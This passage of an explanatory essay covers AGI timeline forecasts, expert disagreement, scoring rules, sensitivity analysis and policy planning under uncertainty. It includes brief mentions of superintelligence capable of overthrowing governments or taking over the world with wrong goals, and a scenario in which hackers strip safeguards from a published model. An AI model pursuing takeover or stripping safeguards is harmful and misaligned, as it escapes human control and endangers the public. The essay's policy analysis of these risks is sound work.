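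Ord's argument depends on the experts being about equally well informed, which changes over time. A forecast from March 2026 was made without the mathematical results of the autumn or METR's findings at Anthropic, so averaging it equally with a November forecast would give old evidence too much weight. If we can identify a mistake on one side, it is also better to correct it than to broaden the forecast to include it. But nobody has yet shown that the experts with short timelines, or those with long ones, are making such a mistake about AGI as a whole.

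### Adjusting for errors in the model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters widen their forecasts because their model might be wrong. For *AI 2027*, their model put the median date for a superhuman coder (slightly more capable than an automated coder) at December 2028. Eli Lifland suspected the model had faults he hadn't found, so he used 2030 instead. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He adjusted the newer model's dates less because the group had tested that model more thoroughly.

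The suspicion was reasonable, because the group kept finding things it had left out. Until 2026, for instance, the model didn't include the time companies need to retrain their AI with improved methods.

Brendan Halstead made a similar change that August. The model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

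That change is equivalent to a mixture that gives 80% weight to the model's forecast and 20% to a slower world, where the chances are only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. It doubles the chance of waiting until after January 2035, from about 10% to 20%. Halstead didn't present the change this way, but anyone making such an adjustment can use this calculation to check whether they believe in the slower world it implies.

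Kokotajlo saw no reason to widen his forecast. Three ways of estimating the date agreed, so he made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's. He also moved his date a month earlier to account for events unfolding at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

Unknown errors can also make a forecast too slow. The model's error in November was to give too low a probability to the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, and moving every date later would have made that error worse. Halstead did correct the forecast in both directions for the time between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at everything. Halstead ruled out some of the model's longest delays because the model leaves out faster chip production, and some of its shortest because real research may have bottlenecks that the model lacks.

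### What forecasters expected in 2026

The estimates below show how wide the disagreement was in 2026. The people in the table were forecasting different things.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | About one in three within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
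| Ege Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Toby Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| Expert panel, April to May | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

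Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave his estimate in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He defines superintelligence as AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, but he thinks AI could well meet it by the end of 2027.

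Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts in another podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can make enormous progress by improving its own methods while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Neither considers the gap very large, and they agree the world needs a plan in either case.

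Erdil's two forecasts fit together as a mixture of a fast path and a slower one. If the fast path has a 20% chance and leads to full automation well before 2040, the slower path must have a 37.5% chance of producing it by 2040 for his median to be that year (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). Quoting only his median would leave out the 20% chance of a very different world before 2029.

The panel's figures come from the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey defines AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which may be some time after it first appears.

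The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these to 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. Reporting that experts "expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

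Christiano gives a one-in-three chance within a year, while the panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039 for a milestone that is easier in most respects. Part of the gap arises because Christiano assumes nobody slows down, and part comes from what happened between May and November. But Christiano also seems to put far more weight than the typical panellist on AI improving itself quickly.

One accurate prediction can make a forecasting method look more reliable than it is. In about 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That now looks quite possible. Legg relied on estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second. The roboticist Hans Moravec also relied on such estimates, but he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040.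 If Legg turns out to be right, we will learn little about the method from his success unless we also count the people who used it and got other dates.

### Does a broad forecast say anything?

A forecast can range from three years to a hundred and still contain claims that people can dispute. The invented mixture gives AGI a 46% chance of arriving within five years and an 18% chance of taking more than twenty. Someone who calls AGI a distant fantasy must reject the 46%, and someone who calls it inevitable within twenty years must reject the 18%.

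Scoring rules can also show whether a forecast's breadth was justified. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives it 50%. The first will score 0.01 if AGI arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't, while the second will score 0.25 either way. The first forecaster can expect the better score only if the real chance is above 70%. The rule doesn't reward vagueness, because a forecaster with good reason to say 90% will do worse on average by saying 50%.

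AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of its arrival can be scored only once, and we can't learn much about a forecaster from one score. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce results much sooner. Forecasters can also use milestones to update the weights in a mixture, provided they write down beforehand how likely each milestone is under each part of the mixture.

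Erdil, for example, expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster who starts at *p* = 60% gives this a 60% chance if present methods suffice for AGI and a 20% chance if they don't. The probability that present methods suffice then rises to 82% if AI reaches this milestone and falls to 43% if it doesn't. Even an impressive milestone would leave that probability unchanged if it were equally likely in both cases.

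### How much depends on arbitrary choices?

A more serious objection is that the long tail comes from made-up numbers. A commenter on the explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called Davidson's approach "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear first trial and that nobody could sensibly assign a probability to one. Davidson agreed that the first-trial probability mattered more than any other input and was hard to determine. He thought reasonable people could differ from his values by a factor of three or more.

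The commenter is right that 1956 was not an experiment with a known chance of success. But a forecaster who refuses to choose a number for missing breakthroughs usually ends up with a forecast based on trends alone, which amounts to setting *p* at 100%. It is better to choose a number openly and test how much the answer depends on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such tests, called sensitivity analyses, for the influential forecasting models. The next table shows one for the invented example, with one input changed at a time.

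| Change to the example | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 65% | 82% |
| Chance that present methods suffice is 30% | 27% | 45% | 71% |
| Chance that present methods suffice is 90% | 64% | 84% | 93% |
| AGI needs one breakthrough | 58% | 79% | 93% |
| AGI needs four breakthroughs | 42% | 55% | 64% |
| Breakthroughs come at 0.03 a year | 42% | 55% | 63% |
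| Breakthroughs come at 0.3 a year | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| Present methods work more slowly (A is 40%, 70% and 90%) | 28% | 53% | 78% |

The five-year figure depends mostly on whether present methods are enough and how fast they work. Forecasters can at least gather evidence about both from benchmarks, milestones and the pace of work inside AI companies. The twenty-year figure depends more on the number and rate of breakthroughs, and there is very little evidence about either. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest for the twenty-year figure, which a forecaster should give as a range, here 63% to 98%, and explain which assumptions produce each end.

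The table changes only one input at a time, but several could be wrong together. If present methods had only a 30% chance of being enough and AGI otherwise needed four breakthroughs, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall from 65% to 28%. That is still a substantial chance for a forecaster who thinks AGI probably needs four ideas that nobody has had.

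## How can people act while several futures stay open?

Two people who accept the same forecast may still choose different plans. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently. People therefore can't decide what to do from a probability distribution for AGI alone, even a perfect one.

For decades, planners in other fields have worked without reliable forecasts. Some write a few contrasting scenarios, as Wack did at Shell, and test a policy in each. Others use a computer to generate hundreds of futures or more, then look for the ones in which a plan fails.

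### A ban on open models, tried in five scenarios

In April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, completed *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers. It is organised around two questions. Does AI take over AI research and make progress fast, or does progress level off and leave AI with narrower uses? And does one developer dominate, or do several compete? It contains five scenarios, each with two endings.

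CFG listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. One was whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether anyone has published the weights of a very powerful model, the numbers it learns in training, which let other people run and alter it. Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

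To test a policy, a planner imagines that governments adopt it early in every scenario, then works out what would change. Suppose the policy is a law passed in 2026 that bans publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governments pass a similar law in one of CFG's endings, but only in 2028, after hackers get hold of a powerful model. The last column of the table is a rough reading of the scenarios, not CFG's own assessment.

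| Scenario | What happens | Effect of the early law |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau, first ending | AI hits technical limits, and open models help to make it cheap and widely available | Harmful |
| Plateau, second ending | Hackers remove the safeguards from a published model and attack companies and local governments | Very helpful |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them | Harmful, because it removes open competitors |
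| Diplomacy | A major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs | Probably helpful, since nobody can recall published weights |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for a decisive advantage | Small, unless both countries adopt it |
| Takeoff | Automated AI research leads to superintelligence | Small, because companies can still use their AI internally |

The law does well in some futures and badly in others, so the next step is to change it and test it again. Governments could require a few months' delay before a model is published, and use the time to help small organisations fix their security. That would help open competitors survive in Big AI and give hospitals and town councils some protection in the second Plateau ending. But hackers would still get the model eventually, so the revised law would work only if defenders used the delay well.

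Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a general reason for testing policies this way in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Restricting access to advanced AI might keep it away from terrorists, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Barak therefore prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He also suspects that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures, which a planner could miss by checking a policy against one disaster at a time.

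CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This law would do the most harm in those futures, so anyone who used only CFG's scenarios would judge it too favorably.

CFG also chose not to give the scenarios probabilities, because it wanted policymakers to consider each one seriously. That avoids false precision, but a policy that fails in two endings out of ten could be excellent or terrible, depending on how likely those two are. Scenarios also go out of date. In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but that is when METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. AI may still reach a plateau, but planners would now have to assume that it happens later and with much more capable systems.

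### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes argued in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) that any small number of stories about the future is bound to be wrong. Their method, robust decision making, is meant for deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. People who use it look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

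Planners begin by listing what they could do, what they can't control and how they will judge the results. They also need a model of how their actions and outside events lead to those results. They then use a computer to test a plan under hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. They study the failures, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Every fixed plan, from keeping current policy to a crash effort, did badly in some futures. They then tried setting ten-year environmental milestones and adjusting policy each year to meet them, but that also failed in some futures. When they added a limit on costs, the plan did well in a wide range of futures, by four different standards of a good outcome. RAND experts, standing in for the people affected, then invented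 surprises to test it further. The plan still failed in a few futures, and anyone who adopted it would knowingly be betting that those futures would not happen.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) report in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that RAND tested the plan against 200 futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120. Most of these failures resulted from a combination of much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than expected.

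The agency then considered a version that took the same first steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set threshold, the agency would act. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more from wet years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version. The original 120 failures don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the method doesn't require anyone to say how likely each future is.

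The method can also expose an assumption that nobody has questioned. In 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a programme that supported insurers after very large terrorist attacks. Two government agencies estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this was one of the two that mattered most. At almost any other level of compensation, the agencies would have concluded that the programme would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. An AI policy could depend just as heavily on one assumption, for example that companies will promptly report any dangerous abilities they find.

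Hydrologists can model how rain reaches an aquifer, but Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-tested model of how AI's abilities will change society. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions, so even a rough model could help planners find the weak points in a plan. But a computer searches only the futures that its model allows. If the model leaves out AI that speeds up its own development, more runs won't show how a plan would cope with it.

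### Actions that depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea and sort actions by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth taking whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through an approach nobody uses today. For governments, these include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking progress and setting up forums for international coordination.

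Other actions suit only certain timelines. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense if AI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and review them as evidence comes in.

A good plan may need both actions that help in every future and actions that help only in some. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord returned to the volcano example, this time supposing that experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. The town will need an evacuation plan whenever the eruption comes, and can prepare one within the year. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which will help only if the town finishes them before the eruption.

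The right moment to act also depends on the problem. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should be based on what AI systems can do, even before companies release the systems. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so government testers need access before its release. Policies on jobs can respond to measured changes in employment and wages. But governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to start before many people lost their jobs.

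They also recommend steady support for AI research and infrastructure on any timeline. Even if this advice holds for every timeline, it still depends on what people want. One of their aims is for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and constant investment makes sense by that standard. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would count faster research as a harm in a future like CFG's Arms Race.

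### Triggers and trip wires

For actions that do depend on a date, planners need to know when to change course. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or largely automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, people relying on longer timelines should revise their assumptions.

Two honest officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether AI had reached either trigger. Naam's comparison suggests that estimates of how long a task AI can complete differ widely between benchmarks and OpenAI's data on its own research. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude "leads" doesn't measure how much of that research Claude has automated.

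Sarma and colleagues have doubts about "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams, mastered benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users extremely quickly, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their meaning when the time comes, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would therefore use such indicators to guide regular reviews, without committing anyone to a particular action.

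However, the same history can support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have done little after each milestone partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what should follow. The water agency's plan did commit it to act at a threshold, and most of the improvement came from that commitment. But the agency had an advantage, because it could measure its gap in volumes of water.

A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic without deciding the response in advance. When AI reaches a trigger, a named official would have, say, 30 days to publish a new assessment and either change the policy or explain why not. Ministers could still make a bad decision, but the review would keep them from missing the trigger.

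Reviews also have to keep up with the technology. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Early in 2026, their own table of indicators listed AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September the best score was 94%.

### A sprint, a slow build or a split

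Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety work has three options. It can sprint, spending everything on projects that finish within two years. It can choose a slow build, training people and founding institutions. Or it can split its money between the two. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher payoffs are better.

| Plan | AI arrives soon (30%) | In a decade (40%) | Later (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
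|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 | 11 |
| Slow build | 0 | 8 | 12 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Split | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 5 |

A plan's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by how likely each future is. For the slow build, it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 12, or 6.8. A plan's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the plan's own payoff. If AI arrives later, the sprint earns 1 and the slow build earns 12, so the sprint's regret is 11.

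A foundation should choose the slow build if it wants the highest expected value, and the split if it wants to keep its largest possible regret small. The split is also the only plan that earns at least 6 in every future, so it fits Lempert and colleagues' idea of a robust plan.

The foundation can also work out how likely early arrival would have to be for each plan to have the highest expected value. If the other two futures keep their relative chances, the slow build is best below about 35%, the split between about 35% and 55%, and the sprint above that. The foundation now puts the chance of early arrival at 30%, close enough to 35% that one surprising month could change its choice.

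### What is wrong with minimising regret?

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan with the least regret rather than the one with the most impact. In the full transcript of 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he imagines spending three and a half years on a book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but he says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by asking, "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?"

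Textbooks on decision theory include a rule for minimising the largest regret, so Ord's remark is a little too strong. But the people he has in mind aren't following that rule, because they imagine how they would feel if AI made their long project useless and forget how they would feel in 2040 if they had never started it. In the example, the sprint has the largest regret, so anyone who counted both kinds of regret would never choose it.

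A different weakness of the formal rule is that it ignores probabilities. If the chance of early arrival fell from 30% to 1%, the largest regrets would stay the same and the rule would still favour the split. The foundation would then give up about a third of the expected value it could get from the slow build. The rule is more attractive when nobody can agree on the probabilities.

People sometimes prefer the regret rule because they fear a catastrophe, but including the catastrophe in the payoffs is usually clearer. If being unprepared for early AI would be a disaster, the slow build should score perhaps −10 in that future instead of 0. Its expected value would then fall to 3.8, and the split would be the best choice under both rules.

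### Specialists in a shared portfolio

Organisations can split the work among themselves instead of each dividing its own time. The same row of the table could describe ten research groups, five of which sprint while the other five build slowly, so that the community as a whole hedges. The payoffs fit this case, because five sprinting groups achieve 60% of what all ten would, and the first people to work on an urgent problem often achieve the most.

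This is roughly what Ord recommends. Somebody should be preparing for each plausible timeline, and individuals should choose which to work on based on their own opportunities and what others are already doing. If nine out of ten groups are doing work meant to produce results quickly, the tenth will probably do more good with longer-term work, even if its members expect AI soon. But nobody coordinates all this work, though funders are probably in the best position to notice what is missing.

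Like Ord's book, other long projects can be worth doing even after a large discount. Suppose a five-year project loses half its expected value because AI may arrive first. If it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the best short project, it is still worth five times as much. In general, if AI has a probability *q* of making the long project useless, that project is the better choice only if it would otherwise achieve more than 1/(1 − *q*) times as much as the short one. This threshold is 2 times at 50%, 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%.

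Differences that large do occur. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. In his essay for Forethought he says that more than 10,000 people have joined, and that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Most new organisations achieve far less. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best only about half the time once they allow for early AI.

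### Does keeping options open become an excuse for delay?

An official who hears that AI could arrive in two years or in thirty may decide to wait until the experts know more. It is reasonable to worry about this delay, because several futures are easier to discuss than to budget for, and a ministry could spend years commissioning scenarios. CFG's scenarios took eight months to write, and the team had to revise them because AI had changed in that time.

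The example shows why waiting is usually a poor choice. In a fourth plan, the foundation waits until the date is clearer before it starts to build. This plan might earn 0, 4 and 9 in the three futures. The slow build does at least as well in each of them, so no set of probabilities could make waiting the better choice.

Waiting makes sense when acting now would be hard to undo and better information will arrive in time to use it. A government might wait to see which jobs disappear before it designs retraining courses. To stop this from turning into general delay, it could say what it is waiting for, when it expects to know, and what it will do in the meantime.

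### Should an early arrival count for more?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of Ord's argument but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. 80,000 Hours quotes his reasons, which are that few people work on the problem now, that it is easier to make useful plans for a world that looks like today's, and that early AI would be more dangerous. He also thinks early arrival is quite likely, and gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

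To include the argument about extra importance in the example, we can multiply every payoff in the early future by the same number. The split overtakes the slow build when that number reaches about 1.3, and the sprint becomes the best option only at about 2.8. A modest extra weight is therefore a reason to hedge, but only a large one justifies betting everything on early arrival. The foundation should also avoid counting the same advantage twice, since the sprint's payoff of 10 may already reflect how few people are working on the problem.

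Greenblatt's last reason may be the most important: he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer. The table instead gives the sprint payoffs of only 2 and 1 in the later futures. If both were 6, the sprint's expected value would be 7.2, the highest of the three plans. Two people could agree on every date and still choose different plans because they disagree about how useful urgent work would be if AI takes longer.

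Ord agreed with basically all of Greenblatt's points but said they don't apply equally to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 probably shouldn't give that up for a one-year project. Yoshua Bengio shouldn't abandon his work on a fundamentally different way of making AI safe, either. That work might come too late, but if governments agree to delay superintelligence, they will need a safer method.

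### Measures that seem right on any timeline

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that debating when AGI will arrive is mostly a waste of effort. They believe the danger already justifies a pause, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. They also complain that people abandon good projects after every new forecast and spend months looking for quicker projects, which often turn out worse.

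They are right about the second problem, and anyone whose strategy changes with each new model should probably look for a more robust strategy. But a pause isn't obviously right on every timeline. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, thinks it is too early to pause. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but warns that developers could accumulate computing power while it lasted, or gather just below the limit and race ahead when it ended. How serious these problems are depends partly on how close AI is and how long the restrictions would need to last.

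A forecast is worth arguing about if a different answer would change the plan. In the example, raising the chance of early arrival from 30% to 40% changes the best choice, but raising it from 10% to 20% does not. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting research also helps people who have chosen a flexible plan see what to watch and when to reconsider.

Kokotajlo and Erdil show that people can agree on a good deal without settling the date. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. If the foundation used these figures as its chance of early arrival, it would choose the split or the sprint with Kokotajlo's and the slow build with Erdil's, so their disagreement could change how it spends its money. But according to Patel, who interviewed them in November 2026, they agreed that the world needs a plan in either case, and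 that people should stop antagonising China now if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Negotiators would need years to build enough trust for such a treaty, so waiting for a firm date before starting would be risky at either probability.
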